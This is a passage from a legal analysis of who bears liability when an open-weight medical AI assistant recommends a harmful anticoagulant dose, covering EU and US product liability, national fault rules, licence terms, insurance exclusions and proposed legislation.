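It is harder to argue that an assistant is defective because it shows no confidence level beside each answer. No EU rule expressly requires one, and under the directive a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective. The argument is stronger if the software detected uncertainty about the dose but did not display it. A badly calibrated confidence display could also be a defect, because it would give doctors a false reason to trust a wrong answer.

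The patient would still have to connect the missing information to the bleed. Bleeding is a typical result of an overdose, but less clearly of a missing warning. The hospital could cite experiments in which showing users a system's confidence did not reliably stop them from accepting its errors. The patient would therefore do better to rely mainly on the wrong dose and use the missing information as a second argument.

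### Weights released before the new rules

Which directive applies depends on when the product reached the market or entered service, not when the patient was injured. The new directive originally covered products released "after 9 December 2026" and the old one only those released before that date, so neither would have covered products released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

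Suppose the technology company released its weights in March 2026, the small firm published its medical version in June, and the hospital started using its assistant in January 2027:

| Defendant | Relevant event | Directive that probably applies |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Release in March 2026 | 1985 |
| Small firm | Release in June 2026 | 1985 |
| Hospital | First use in January 2027 | 2024 |

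The hospital would be liable under the new rules even if the defect came from the old weights, because it built those weights into a new product. The companies could argue that their products were released earlier, so the new rules don't apply to them. The directive's wording supports this argument. It refers to the moment when a software component reaches the market, which suggests that each component has its own date.

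The patient might answer that every download is a new product. EU product safety law applies to each individual item, so a toaster first sold in 2027 must meet the 2027 rules even if its design is years older. If courts treat downloads the same way, the new directive would cover a copy that the hospital downloaded in January 2027. The companies would say that they published the file only once. Both positions are reasonable, and no court has decided between them.

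If the hospital's assistant was already in use before 9 December, the old rules apply until someone substantially modifies it. The modified version counts as a new product from the date of the change. A hospital that fine-tunes its model again in 2027, in a way that changes its performance and increases the risk, would therefore come under the new rules. It would also restart the ten-year period after which patients can normally no longer claim.

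The 1985 directive gives the patient neither the new right to evidence nor the new presumptions. It defines a product as any movable item, including electricity, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether this includes standalone software. *Veedfald* would help the patient show that the hospital was a producer, but the product in that case was a fluid, not software.

### National transposition

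The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, was due to vote on its bill on 8 October (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the new German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. The government's bill omitted the directive's phrase about making a product for one's own use, but it defined a manufacturer as anyone who develops or makes a product, which is broad enough to include a hospital.

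Austria's product liability bill is late. The draft was open for consultation until 12 November, and by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

A delay could affect patients at public and private hospitals differently. Private parties generally can't enforce a directive directly against each other, so a patient at a private hospital would depend on courts interpreting the old national law generously. But in *Marshall* (1986), the Court of Justice let a dietician rely on a directive against her employer, a public health authority in England. From 9 December, a patient at a public hospital might likewise be able to rely on the new directive's clear and unconditional rules. Patients who lose compensation because their country missed the deadline may also be able to sue the state.

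### Fault-based claims in Germany and France

The patient can sue for careless treatment however old the software is. National law governs these claims, and Germany and France show how much it varies.

In Germany, the Civil Code requires treatment to meet generally accepted professional standards, and a hospital is liable for the staff who provide it. Two rules of proof could help the patient. If the doctor made a gross error, meaning one that would make no sense to a competent doctor, the court presumes that the error caused the injury. Prescribing a full dose without looking at the kidney results might qualify. The court also presumes an error if the harm came from a risk that the hospital could fully control. German courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment. Whether it applies to a language model is uncertain, because the hospital controls which version runs and how staff test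 it but can't predict every answer.

French law also generally requires fault, but has an exception for defective health products. The rule in *Dutrueux* makes public hospitals liable without fault for equipment that fails during care, even if they did not make it. Private hospitals have more protection because France's highest civil court held in 2012 that a care provider that did not make the product is liable only for fault. A patient harmed by an assistant that the hospital bought might therefore have to prove fault if the hospital is private, but not if it is public. This difference matters less if the hospital built the assistant, because it can then be liable as the manufacturer.

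When a doctor's fault deprived the patient of a chance of avoiding the injury, French courts award a share of the loss, even if it is uncertain whether the fault caused the injury. In the example with a 43% probability, a patient with losses of €500,000 could receive about €215,000, whereas a US court would probably award nothing. When nobody is liable and the injury is serious enough, a public fund, ONIAM, may compensate the patient for a medical accident. The usual thresholds include more than 24% permanent impairment or six months off work.

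Since 2021, French law has also required designers of medical devices based on machine learning to make sure users can understand how the devices work. A professional who uses such a device must make sure the patient knows about it. Neither duty expressly requires a confidence level, but a hospital that hid a known weakness from its doctors would struggle to show that it had met the duty to make the device understandable.

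### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed in 2022 to make fault-based claims involving AI easier as well. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

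Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. The AI Act does little for an injured patient, because it mainly creates duties to regulators and does not provide compensation.

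The withdrawn proposal would probably not have helped the patient in the anticoagulant case either. According to its recitals, it did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only given advice, because the injury could then be traced to what the person did. In this case, the doctor decided to give the dose that the assistant had recommended.

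## How is the loss divided among those liable?

A patient who wins against several defendants recovers the loss only once, so the law has to settle how much each defendant pays. This matters most when one of them has no money, and in the anticoagulant case the small firm is the most likely to have none. Licences, contracts and insurance policies can then move the cost again, and open-weight model licences mostly move it towards the hospital.

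### Several and joint liability

Under several liability, each defendant pays damages only in proportion to its fault. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full damages from any one defendant. A defendant that has paid more than its share can demand the excess from the others, a right called contribution.

In an invented example, a US jury awards the patient $1,000,000 and assigns 30% of the fault to the doctor, 50% to the hospital and 20% to the small firm, which is insolvent and uninsured. The jury does not blame the technology company, and the doctor is an independent contractor.

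| | Several liability | Joint liability, with the missing share reallocated by fault |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor pays | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Hospital pays | $500,000 | $625,000 |
| Small firm pays | $0 | $0 |
| Patient receives | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

The doctor and the hospital were at fault in a ratio of three to five, so the doctor takes on $75,000 of the firm's $200,000 share and the hospital takes on $125,000. The patient might collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which would then claim $375,000 from the doctor. In a state that does not reallocate missing shares, the hospital could claim only $300,000 from the doctor and would bear the other $700,000.

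States differ. Florida has abolished joint liability for most negligence claims. In Texas a defendant is generally jointly liable only if its share is above 50%. This hospital, at 50%, would pay half, but at 51% it might have to pay everything. California applies joint liability to economic losses and several liability to pain and suffering. If $400,000 of the award were for medical bills and lost earnings, a California patient would receive all of that and 80% of the remaining $600,000, or $880,000, leaving aside the state's malpractice cap.

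If the hospital employed the doctor, it would also be liable for the doctor's 30%. It would then owe $800,000 under several liability and the full $1 million under joint liability.

Several liability gives defendants a reason to blame someone the patient can't sue. Many states let a jury assign fault to someone who isn't part of the lawsuit, such as a foreign developer outside the court's jurisdiction. If the damages are $1 million, every 10% of the fault that the hospital shifts to that developer costs the patient $100,000. The patient then has to argue that the absent developer's model was sound, using version records and logs that the hospital holds.

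### Recourse under the EU directive

Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. If the patient's loss were €1,000,000, the patient could collect all of it from the hospital as manufacturer. The hospital would then bear the firm's share if the firm were insolvent. The patient's own fault can reduce the award, for example if they concealed that they were already taking another anticoagulant.

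Once the hospital has paid, Article 14 lets it pursue the other liable businesses, but national law determines how much it can recover from them. National law also determines how much it can recover from the doctor. Under German labour law, for instance, employees who were only slightly negligent do not have to reimburse their employer.

The European Union's directive exempts makers who supply open-source software non-commercially, so the hospital has nobody to pursue under it if the faulty weights were supplied that way.

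There is also a special rule for small software makers. A manufacturer loses its right of recourse against the maker of a defective software component if two conditions are met:

- The maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. EU rules set the limit at fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting linked companies.
- The manufacturer agreed by contract to waive the right.

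The rule makes sense when a start-up negotiates with a large manufacturer, which can ask for a lower price in return. A small firm could try to put the same waiver in the licence for a free download. If the waiver were valid, the hospital would give up its claim without getting a discount. The patient could still sue the firm.

The directive does not specify whether a large developer can obtain such a waiver. The waiver's validity probably depends on national contract law, since Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, though a hospital could argue that a rule for small makers implies that nobody else may have one. National contract law may still help the hospital, since German courts, for example, can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses.

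If nobody liable can pay, member states may compensate the patient through a public or industry scheme, but the directive does not oblige them to have one.

### Licences that come with the weights

The terms a hospital accepts when it downloads a model vary, and three sets show the range. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers a family of general-purpose models. OpenAI releases its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, with a separate usage policy. Alibaba used the same licence for Qwen3-235B, the model at Saint-Luc in Brussels. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) cover MedGemma, its medical model.

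| | Llama 3.2 | gpt-oss, under Apache 2.0 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Losses for which the developer excludes liability to the user | Lost profits and indirect losses | Nearly all | All, including direct losses |
| User must indemnify the developer | Yes, for third-party claims over its use | No general duty | Yes, expressly including injuries |
| Medical restrictions | No unlicensed practice of medicine | None in the licence | No unlicensed practice or automated healthcare decisions |
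| Regulatory clearance | User must obey the law | Not mentioned | User must seek it where it applies |

All these exclusions apply only as far as the law allows. Meta's is narrower than Google's because it does not list direct losses. A hospital could argue that the money it paid the patient was a direct loss, and that it can therefore still claim contribution from Meta. It could not sue for breach of a promise, because Meta promised nothing about the model's accuracy.

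An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and here the hospital makes it to the developer. Suppose the 20% share in the invented example belonged to a solvent technology company with terms like Google's. The company would pay its $200,000 and then demand that the hospital repay it, along with its legal costs. The hospital would then bear $700,000 of the loss instead of $500,000, even though the jury had found the company partly at fault.

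The hospital could contest that demand. California law governs both Meta's and Google's terms, and California courts generally do not read a broad indemnity as covering the protected party's own active negligence unless the wording makes that clear. Neither company's clause mentions the company's own negligence. Meta's indemnity is also in a clause on intellectual property, so a hospital could argue that it covers only intellectual property disputes, though the words "any claim by any third party" make that argument difficult.

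### Medical use and regulatory clearance

None of these licences bans doctors from using the model. Meta's *Use Policy* prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine, which does not describe a licensed doctor who consults an assistant. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated healthcare decisions that affect people's rights or well-being. In the anticoagulant case a doctor made the decision, so the hospital probably complied. It might not have complied if the assistant had entered prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

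Developers also discourage medical use in statements outside the licence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* reports that the larger model did better than the company's own o4-mini on a set of health questions, and adds that the models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". A hospital that ignores this does not breach the Apache licence, but OpenAI could cite the statement to show that it had not offered a medical product and had warned users. A patient's lawyer would cite the health scores from the same announcement. Google similarly describes MedGemma as not yet "clinical-grade" on the page that suggests medical uses for it.

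Google's terms for MedGemma are the most explicit about regulators. Users must seek any health authorisation that applies to them, and must not use the model in a way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. Google can end the licence if it reasonably believes a regulator may treat it that way. The hospital would then have to delete the model and every version derived from it, including any the hospital made itself. A hospital could therefore lose its assistant even if it had complied with every rule.

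As a licence condition, Meta's use policy for Llama 4 requires licensees to disclose known dangers of their AI system to end users. A hospital that had measured a 22.5% error rate for patients with poor kidney function and kept it from its doctors would probably breach this condition. The patient could not enforce the condition, but could use it as evidence that the hospital had agreed to pass on such warnings.

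European hospitals also need to check whether they have a licence. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, companies based in the EU receive no rights to Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but they may use finished products that companies outside the EU have built on them. A hospital in Brussels could therefore buy an assistant based on one of these models from a company outside the EU, but could not build its own.

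### Whom the terms bind

A licence binds a hospital that accepts it. The hospital can accept by clicking a button or, under Meta's and Google's terms, by using the model. US courts enforce terms that a user clicked to accept more readily than terms the user may never have seen. Meta and Google also require anyone who redistributes their models to include a copy of the agreement. In the anticoagulant case, the hospital may therefore owe the technology company an indemnity even though it downloaded the model from the small firm.

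The patient never agreed to the developer's disclaimer, and claims for negligence or a defective product do not depend on a contract. The disclaimer can still affect the patient's case, because a court may use it to decide what the developer took responsibility for, as in *Sampson v. HeartWise*.

EU law goes further, because Article 15 of the directive prevents both contracts and national law from limiting or excluding a business's liability to the injured person. A hospital form in which patients accept the risks of AI would not block a product liability claim. Article 15 does not protect the hospital against the developer, so the licence indemnities could still apply between the two.

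### What a signed contract can add

A hospital that pays for a model can negotiate terms that no download offers:

- a warranty that the model passed specified tests, such as adjusting doses for kidney function
- an indemnity from the vendor for patients' claims that a fault in the model causes
- notice before the vendor changes the model, and prompt notice of faults that other customers report
- access to test results and logs if a patient sues
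- proof that the vendor has insurance

Notice is hard to replace, because the developer of a downloaded model can't see a dosing fault at one hospital and warn the rest.

An indemnity may not cover the hospital's whole loss, because vendors often cap their liability at one year's fees. If the hospital in the invented example paid $100,000 a year under such a cap, it would recover at most $100,000 of its $625,000. It should therefore ask the vendor to exclude patients' injuries from the cap. An indemnity from the insolvent firm would be nearly worthless unless an insurer covered it.

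A hospital that prefers open weights can get some of this protection by paying a company to test and maintain its copy of the model. The company will probably not accept responsibility for faults in the original model unless it can test for them, and it will charge more for accepting that responsibility. Even if the licence is free, the hospital has to pay for this protection or carry the risk itself.

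### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Malpractice insurance would normally cover the doctor's share and most of the hospital's. In Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025), Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. She added that some insurers were introducing special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, and that these may treat FDA-approved tools differently from experimental ones. An assistant that a hospital built from downloaded weights would count as experimental. ProAssurance, another malpractice insurer, warned in May 2025 that policies written before AI became widespread may not adequately cover errors that AI contributes to.

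General liability insurance, which covers injuries outside professional care, is changing faster. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
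|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations cover |

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning model that can create text. The definition therefore covers the anticoagulant assistant. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only some causal connection, so an insurer could refuse to pay for the bleed even though the doctor's mistake also contributed to it.

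Whether a hospital is insured can depend on how a court classifies the patient's claim. The malpractice policy should cover a malpractice claim. But if the hospital neglected a software correction and the court calls that ordinary negligence, the malpractice insurer may argue that the claim belongs under the general liability policy, where CG 40 47 could exclude it. Classifying the claim as ordinary negligence also often removes the cap on damages, so the hospital could face a larger award with no insurance. The hospital could reduce that risk by buying both policies from one insurer or having both insurers confirm in writing how they would treat claims involving the assistant.

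Software companies usually buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers losses from faulty professional work. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion applies to the use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's procedures for AI. A fine-tuner with this exclusion would have almost no cover for its main business. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that courts may refuse to enforce an exclusion that removes all of a policy's cover, for example if an insurer rejected a malpractice claim because the policyholder had used AI in its marketing. That argument is weaker when the AI itself recommended a harmful dose.

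If the small firm in the invented example had been insured for its $200,000 share, its insurer would generally still have had to pay after the firm became insolvent. The doctor would then have paid $300,000 and the hospital $500,000. If the firm's policy had excluded AI, the doctor would have paid $75,000 more and the hospital $125,000 more under joint liability with reallocation. Under several liability, the patient would have gone without the $200,000. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance.

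It is not yet clear how common these exclusions will become. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators to approve them, but that some might instead cover AI for a higher premium. Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover by revising definitions, which a hospital could miss if it looks only for an exclusion with "AI" in the title.

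Some buyers are combining their cover. *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a survey of 600 digital health executives by the insurer Beazley. The share of firms buying a single policy for several kinds of risk rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. Beazley points out that one injury involving AI can lead to claims under malpractice, cyber, technology and general liability policies at once. Beazley sells this kind of insurance, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, separate policies do leave room for each insurer to blame another. Among Beazley's own claims over the past decade, medical negligence was the most frequent and most expensive cause, followed by improper supervision.

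Specialist AI cover may be hard to find from ordinary insurers. InsureReinsure's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner has added AI coverages to a list of "generally unavailable" insurance. Brokers can more easily place coverages on that list with insurers not licensed in the state, but the state's guarantee fund does not pay claims if such an insurer fails. Hospitals in England's National Health Service have less to negotiate, because NHS Resolution confirms that the indemnity schemes it runs for the service cover clinical care involving AI.

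## Who should bear the loss?

Under current law, the hospital and the doctor would probably bear most of the loss in the anticoagulant case. Groups representing doctors, hospitals and device makers want to change who bears such losses or the related duties, and US senators have introduced two bills that would change the law in opposite directions. A good rule would place the loss on someone who can prevent the error cheaply, knows about the risk and can insure against it, and would ensure that the patient is compensated.

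### What open weights change

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For a hosted model, that is often the vendor, because one correction reaches every customer.

Who should bear the loss from an open-weight model depends on where the fault arose. Suppose a test for dosing errors costs $1,000 in staff time and 500 hospitals download the same faulty weights. The developer could find the fault for $1,000, while the hospitals would spend $500,000 in total if each tested for it separately. A hospital that fine-tunes the model still has to run its own test, but it will know what to look for if the developer publishes its test results.

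Each party also knows only part of the risk. The developer knows which tests the model failed, the hospital has the logs, and the doctor knows the patient.

A vendor can raise its price to cover the cost of insurance, but a developer that gives its weights away cannot. If 1,000 hospitals use a model and injuries cost an average of $5,000 per hospital each year, a vendor can charge each hospital $5,000 more. A developer of free weights, if held liable for the same injuries, would owe $5 million a year and collect nothing from the hospitals. The hospital already buys malpractice insurance, and an injured patient can find the hospital and sue it locally.

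In the anticoagulant case, it therefore makes most sense for the hospital to pay the patient and for the two companies to have a duty to disclose what they know. The argument for making the hospital pay is weaker if the hospital is small, has no one who can test a model, and uses the firm's version unchanged.

### Protection for doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a brief on 29 October 2026 that assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when they don't control how others develop and deploy it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA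 also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses. Google's terms for MedGemma contain such a clause.

In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product to be held responsible for that product's harmful errors. *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution for the Kentucky Medical Association's August 2026 meeting, applied similar reasoning to health insurers. If an insurer used AI to dictate what care was medically necessary, the insurer and its software vendors would share malpractice liability for any harm.

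The AMA's best argument is that a doctor may be able to do little to prevent the injury. Bettelheim reports the AMA's example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to verify.

But the doctor in the anticoagulant case could have prevented the harm in a minute by opening the kidney results, and immunity would remove one reason to look. Much would depend on the words "as intended". If the hospital's instructions told doctors to check kidney function first, the doctor did not use the assistant as intended and would not be immune. If the instructions didn't mention it, the doctor might escape liability for an omission that would otherwise be malpractice. Malpractice law already excuses doctors who could not reasonably have caught an error. Immunity would spare those doctors a lawsuit, but it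 would also protect some who were careless.

Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* quotes an earlier AMA policy that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and avert harm. When a hospital has fine-tuned the model and holds the logs, that is mostly the hospital rather than the technology company. The rule on required use wouldn't apply, because the hospital offered the assistant to its doctors without requiring them to use it.

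State medical boards have leaned toward holding doctors liable. In 2024, the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the doctor solely liable, whereas the AMA believed in shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who helped devise the follow-or-reject grid, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on doctors. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

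In the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, delegates also call for labels on AI outputs that disclose the algorithm's level of confidence, which no US or EU rule expressly requires. A doctor who dismissed a low-confidence warning would be in a weak position under current law, but under the proposed shield might still claim protection for having used the tool as intended. A shield law could settle this by excluding doctors who ignore a specific warning.

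### Who should monitor the model

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because the systems are opaque and their flaws are hard to find. A vendor that serves hundreds of hospitals can also spot a pattern that any one hospital would see only as a single odd answer.

That argument doesn't work for a downloaded model, whose developer receives no logs. But hospitals that use the same weights could get some of the benefit of central monitoring by reporting dangerous answers to a shared register, which the developer could also read.

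AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods of evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes monitoring after release that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That objection is reasonable for low-risk products, since a tool that drafts routine letters doesn't need the same checks as one that recommends anticoagulant doses. For dosing tools, though, lighter monitoring would leave more rare faults unnoticed until they affected patients. New duties that applied only to authorised devices would also make those devices more expensive relative to assistants that hospitals build themselves.

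### Whether liability would end free releases

Open-source advocates fear that developers will stop publishing weights if they have to pay for what others do with them. The argument was prominent in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from very large models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that the bill would hold original developers liable for other people's misuse, although no developer can predict every use of its model. The governor vetoed the bill.

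The insurance example shows why the fear is reasonable. A university with no income from its model could not take on even a small risk of a million-dollar award. If it withdrew the model, hospitals would lose a way to keep patient data on their own servers, and researchers would lose weights they can inspect.

However, nobody has shown that liability for injuries would stop large companies from releasing weights, which they often do to attract customers or developers to their other products. The argument also supports a narrower exemption than its proponents usually want. A complete exemption would in effect make injured patients help pay for free software. Lawmakers could instead exempt only non-commercial releases, as the EU does, or hold developers liable only for faults in the version they released.

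### Two bills in Congress

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which would give developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. That September, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), which would do nearly the opposite by creating a federal product liability claim for harm from AI.

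| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Immune if it disclosed enough | Liable if its original weights were defective |
| Small firm | Immune if it disclosed enough | Liable for a defective design or missing warning |
| Hospital that fine-tuned the model | Possibly immune for the model's errors | Liable as a developer |
| Doctor | Remains liable under state law | Remains liable under state law |
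| Disclosed limits | A condition of immunity | Evidence that the warnings were adequate |
| Free releases | No special rule | No exemption |

Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act is close to becoming law. AIP's page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. PolicyRisk's page *AI LEAD Act* still listed that bill as "Introduced" in August 2026. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

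### Disclosure as the price of immunity

The RISE Act would protect a developer from claims over errors that its AI makes when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. Before deployment, the developer would have to publish:

- a model card covering training data, performance, intended uses and limitations
- a model specification, including any hidden instructions to the model and the guidance given to people who rated its answers
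- clear documentation for professionals of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses

The developer could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure mode. Immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

The real advantage of Lummis's bill for open-weight models is that it would give developers a reason to tell hospitals what can go wrong, even though the two will never negotiate. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis denies that the bill grants blanket immunity and says professionals remain responsible for their advice.

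The bill's weakness is its disclosure standard. Developers would have to tell professionals only about the limitations they know of, so a firm that never tested its model on patients with poor kidney function would have nothing to report. The model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, but that achieves little if the peers don't test either. The bill doesn't mention calibration, so a developer that never measured it would also have nothing to report. It also wouldn't require a confidence level beside each answer.

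The documents must also reach "learned professionals", and the doctors in the anticoagulant case never saw the download page. A court would have to decide whether publishing a warning there was enough. If it was, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault could keep its immunity by updating the page within 30 days, even though every downloaded copy would still give the wrong dose.

The bill might also protect the hospital. It defines a developer as including anyone who trains or modifies an AI product, so a hospital that did either and published the required documents could claim immunity for the assistant's errors. The hospital would probably still be liable for the negligence of a doctor it employed, but not for that of an independent contractor. If both the hospital and the firm were immune in the earlier example of a $1 million award, a patient in a state with several liability might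 receive only the doctor's $300,000 share. Congress could avoid this by limiting immunity to developers that don't also treat the patient, and by making immunity depend on specified tests as well as disclosure of known limitations.

### Product liability for AI

The AI LEAD Act would settle several questions that US courts have left open. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Act's definition of an AI system includes any "software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that can make recommendations. Weights might qualify as a data system, and the assistant clearly would. Developers would be strictly liable for defects present at "sale or distribution", but not for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. Distribution seems to include a free download.

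The hospital would count as a developer because it fine-tuned the model. It might also have to pay the small firm's share, because under the bill a deployer can be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. With the same $1 million award, the hospital could owe its own $500,000 and the insolvent firm's $200,000. The patient would then be paid in full if the doctor could pay the other $300,000. This would give hospitals a strong reason to check who published a model before downloading it.

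A hospital that used a model unchanged and as intended could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and already a defendant. This would help a hospital with a commercial supplier much more than one that downloaded weights from an overseas laboratory. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits, but a court order against a developer that did not would leave existing copies on hospital servers.

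Under the bill, disclosing a limitation would help a developer but would not make it immune. If a hospital deliberately used OpenBioLLM for treatment decisions against Saama's advice and caused an injury, the hospital would be liable as a developer. Saama could still be liable too, because the bill covers products that are dangerous when people misuse them in a foreseeable way. The bill would also void terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which puts the standard "as is" licence in doubt.

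Supporters compare AI with products such as car brakes and aspirin, to which product liability already applies. The comparison works better for a finished assistant than for general-purpose weights, whose developer doesn't choose the medical use. Applying the law to past conduct would be harder to justify, because a developer that released weights for free in 2024 could no longer decide against it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the bill would cover new lawsuits over old injuries, which raises questions of fairness.

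An Illinois General Assembly bill instead defines a developer to exclude anyone who uses an open-source system without substantially modifying it. This would help a hospital that ran downloaded weights unchanged, but not the company that released them. The bill's definition of a deployer leaves out businesses with fewer than 10,000 users. Saint-Luc's assistant had 1,028 users in its first five months, so a similar US hospital might not count as a deployer.

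### Utah and federal limits on state law

Utah has an AI office that can temporarily relax state rules for companies testing new products. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Doctronic, is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has bought malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that Utah was considering shared liability. He described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI laboratories over who should control AI agents and be responsible for them.

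Doctronic's insurance gives patients someone to claim against, and a company that runs its own service can monitor and correct it. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that control over a copy a hospital has downloaded. Utah could give patients similar protection in that case by requiring the hospital, or a firm it pays to maintain the model, to carry the insurance.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks in return. Hospitals wouldn't learn from those disclosures how often a model gets doses wrong. The patient's claims would probably survive, because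 general malpractice and product liability law doesn't target model development, but a state law that made developers liable for how they trained a model might not.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader draft that Senate negotiators had in September. It included a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. The power to block an open-weight model would be useful mainly before its release. The duty of care would help injured patients only if the final law let them sue over breaches and did not override stronger state claims.

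A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so rules such as the Texas disclosure requirements remain in force unless a court or Congress sets them aside.

### Making the hospital pay without proof of fault

Scholars have long proposed simpler alternatives to dividing the loss among several defendants. In 1994 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued that hospitals should be liable, instead of doctors, for malpractice by the doctors who practise in them. A hospital can collect data on errors and redesign how its staff work, which a single doctor can't do.

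A stricter version for AI would make the hospital pay for injuries from its assistant's wrong answers even if nobody was careless. This suits the anticoagulant case well because the patient would have one solvent defendant and would not have to find out which of three organisations introduced the fault. The hospital would also have a reason to choose developers that publish their error rates.

The main objection is that the hospital would pay for injuries the assistant causes without being paid for those it prevents. Suppose an assistant prevents ten serious bleeds and causes two. If few of the ten patients would have won a lawsuit over their bleeds, the hospital may save money by switching off a tool that makes patients safer. The expense would be hardest on small hospitals. One $1 million injury every five years would cost an average of $200,000 a year, half of what Saint-Luc spent on its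 server.

David Vladeck, another law professor, suggested in 2014 that courts could treat all the companies behind an autonomous machine as a common enterprise and hold them liable together. The victim would not have to trace the fault, but with open weights, a developer would share liability with hospitals it has never heard of.

### No-fault compensation

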